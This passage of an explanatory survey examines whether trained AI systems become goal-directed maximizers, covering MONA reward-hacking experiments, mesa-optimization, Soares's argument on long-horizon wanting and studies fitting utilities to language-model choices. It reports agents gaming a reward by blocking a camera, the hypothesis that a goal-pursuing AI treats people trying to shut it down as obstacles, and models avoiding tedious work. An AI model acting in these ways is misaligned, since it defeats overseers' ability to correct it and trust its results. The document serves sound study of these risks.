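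*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens to the camera task without a perfect overseer. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using DeepMind's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of runs, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. MONA never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs. In the MONA runs, the approval came from exact calculations about a policy that does the task properly.

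Heath then replaced these calculations with two simple programs that had learned from examples. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, the other the probability that it was part of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run with this overseer, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training might therefore either improve its work or bring the hacking back.

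## Do trained AI systems become more like maximizers as they improve?

Trained AI systems do become more like maximizers in some respects. As language models improve, their choices contradict one another less often, and in simple gambles several of the newest models pick the option with the higher expected value. But nobody has shown that any of them chooses its actions to maximize one fixed utility function over the state of the world.

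These findings bear on the selection version of the collapse argument, in which the designer's intentions matter little. A company may set out to build a satisficer or an approval-directed agent, but if it trains a network on difficult tasks and keeps whatever scores best, the network might end up pursuing goals of its own. This pressure comes from training and would exist even if nobody wanted an agent. Customers who prefer agents to tools add a separate pressure.

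### A search inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches through possible networks for one that does well on a base objective, such as the number of parcels delivered. The network it finds may itself search through possible plans. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the goal that guides its search the mesa-objective. Training might favour a mesa-optimizer because a short planning procedure takes up much less space than a stored response to every situation, and it can work in new situations, where stored responses fail.

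As with myopic and approval-directed agents, training can't distinguish between mesa-objectives that lead to the same score. If every delivery in training ends at a yellow door, a robot that plans how to reach yellow doors scores as well as one that plans how to deliver parcels. The two robots behave differently only when a customer has a green door.

Hubinger and his co-authors distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural* objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely behaving like a bottle cap, so attributing one to a system only re-describes its behaviour. The selection argument requires an actual mesa-objective, and whether a network has one depends on its internal workings. A mesa-optimizer is also not necessarily dangerous, since a network that searches only through chess moves is as harmless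 as an ordinary chess program.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that nobody can build an AI with the useful ability to solve long-horizon tasks without also getting the worrying tendency to want things. By Soares's definition, an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

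Long tasks in the real world run into surprises. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to its target. Soares considers this almost a tautology. He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one developers trained the system on or asked for. If it isn't, people who try to shut the system down are another obstacle to reaching its target.

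In 2023 Soares pointed out that AI was bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting things. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so by his account they should now show more signs of wanting things. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some support for a link between ability at long tasks and persistence. It reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real software faults. But a model can adapt well in pursuit of whatever goal its user gives it, without having goals of its own.

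Several commenters made this objection to Soares. Suppose someone asks a language model how to achieve X given everything that has gone wrong so far, follows its advice, and asks again after the next setback. The person and the model together pursue X stubbornly, but the person can change X at any time by typing something else. Soares's defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something. That is right by his definition, but wanting in this sense is less alarming. If a delivery robot overcomes every obstacle on today's route and does equally well on a different route tomorrow, it hasn't shown that it has a single ranking of outcomes covering both days.

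A later review of Soares's post lists three other ways to avoid the problem. An AI could want to finish a long task but also want to act with integrity, and the second desire could be strong enough to override the first when they conflict. Developers might build an AI whose wants don't extend to turning against them. Or people could decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals autonomously.

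### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function fits the preferences that language models state. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome a bell curve of utilities with mean μ and variance σ², which implies

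P(model picks *x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a circular preference, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

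The absence of cycles is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that always preferred the longer description would also have none. The result about gambles is less likely to arise by accident. But both results rest only on stated preferences, which depend on how the models are asked. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to a comment on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika later said that such rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. A model's answers with and without reasoning therefore imply different utility functions.

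### Do models act on these preferences?

A maximizer would work harder for an outcome it ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do. They first ranked each of seven models' preferences among outcomes, using the same kind of paired choices. Then they told each model it was in a writing competition, and that an outcome from the top or bottom third of its ranking depended on its entry. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged the entries.

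No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it preferred on any task. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing compared with a prompt with nothing at stake. The models had room to improve, since telling them to try hard raised the quality on all four tasks. They also wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, such as funding for bioweapons.

Readers of Ackerman's summary, *do llms have desires*, suggested the models might have realized that the prizes were fictional. Ackerman replied that the harmful prizes were also fictional but still changed the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The results are good evidence that the fitted utilities were not goals these models worked towards, at least in writing competitions. They don't rule out other goals that the paired choices failed to detect.

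In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (correlation −0.67). Part of this trend comes from weak models that tend to pick an option because of its position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the latter is too small to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

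In the same experiments, models also showed preferences that developers had no obvious reason to train. They chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative and equally long. The difference grew with capability. This fits Soares's claim that a trained system's wants need not match its training target, though avoiding tedious work is very different from resisting shutdown.

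In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues took another approach. They asked models for their probabilities as well as their decisions, then looked for a loss function that would make those decisions optimal. Wang and colleagues describe the result as only moderate coherence.

### Gambling with tokens

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of expected-value reasoning. Models chose between a certain number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that maximizes expected tokens should switch to the certain amount at around 10, which the test records as about 9.5 because it uses whole numbers. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

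Newer OpenAI models also changed their answers less when the researchers altered the format. The researchers suspect that both results occur because newer models calculate the expected value, which is the same in any format. Older models came closer to 10 when they could reason first or see all the choices together, both of which make the calculation easier.

But a model that multiplies 0.5 by 20 may just be doing the calculation the question seems to call for. When the gamble paid dollars and its average value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 went from being risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value to avoid the risk. Claude Opus 5 went from giving up about 5% to 15%. A utility function for money could explain this growing caution, but no utility function for tokens explains why Opus 5's switching point moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together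 or one at a time. Opus 5 also switched at 7.98 when choosing for a human and at 9.48 when choosing for another AI.

Some models behaved consistently without calculating an average. They avoided the risk if a low result meant that a bridge would close or the authorities would seize a bank, and rewording the question hardly changed this. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) likewise distinguish between making coherent investment choices, which the models they studied mostly did, and ignoring details that have no economic importance.

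### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. If an advanced AI fails, they asked, will it consistently pursue the wrong goal, or will it do something different each time? They ran the same model on the same task many times and used a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The measure "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. A delivery van that always stops 3 metres left of the door has a squared bias of 9, no variance and a score of 0. If it instead stops 3 metres left half the time and 3 metres right the other half, it has no bias, a variance of 9 and a score of 1.

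The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. This could be because those tasks are harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error came from variance.

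As Qwen3 models grew, their mistakes on easy questions became more consistent, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate each step of an optimizer minimizing a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers inferred that the networks learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. They concluded that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal.

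RobertM, a writer on LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of coherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also noted that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The small networks in the imitation task had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about whether a capable system would have the wrong goal.

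One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" but keeps the prediction about industrial accidents. It still argues that systems that optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems, so developers shouldn't expect to build one without considerable effort. RobertM answered this only by quoting the language model Claude Opus 4.5, but the quoted argument is convincing. Systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and training still produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random.

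The finding about long reasoning has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

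Even a perfect measure of this kind would not settle whether a model has a goal. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong every time probably lacks some knowledge, while a model with a harmful goal might do something different each time if it has several equally good ways to reach that goal. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training objectives in their tests were about right, and they warn that consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

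### Losing the balance

Some trained systems keep increasing a quantity well past its target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks of 100 steps each, with ten runs per model. Both models usually succeeded when they had to keep one fluctuating quantity near a target. In a harder version, they had to keep two independent quantities near 100, and both models sometimes pushed one quantity far above its target after doing well for many steps. In the worst run that the paper prints, GPT-4o mini kept raising the amount it added, to more than 300 per step, and finished 10,978 above the target.

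In another task, the model had 10 units to divide between two totals at each step. Each unit added to a total earned less as that total grew, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same total at every step from step 11 to step 100, and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about the need for balance helped but did not prevent such failures.

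The models were not maximizing their reward, although their behaviour resembles that of a runaway optimizer, as Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out. In the first of these runs, the model earned 325 points for adding 325 units but lost more than 100,000 points at every step for being so far above the target, and it received both figures. A maximizer of the total would have stopped adding units. Among the explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest are that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier moves, or that training had given them a habit of treating more as better. The second would be closer to what the selection argument predicts, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

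Both models date from 2024 and were small for their time, and the paper gives examples of failures but not their frequency. Newer models may well pass these tests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that larger models have more consistent preferences, but that current models still don't keep a stable persona through long conversations and long agentic tasks. The further a model drifts from its usual persona, the more readily it complies with harmful requests.
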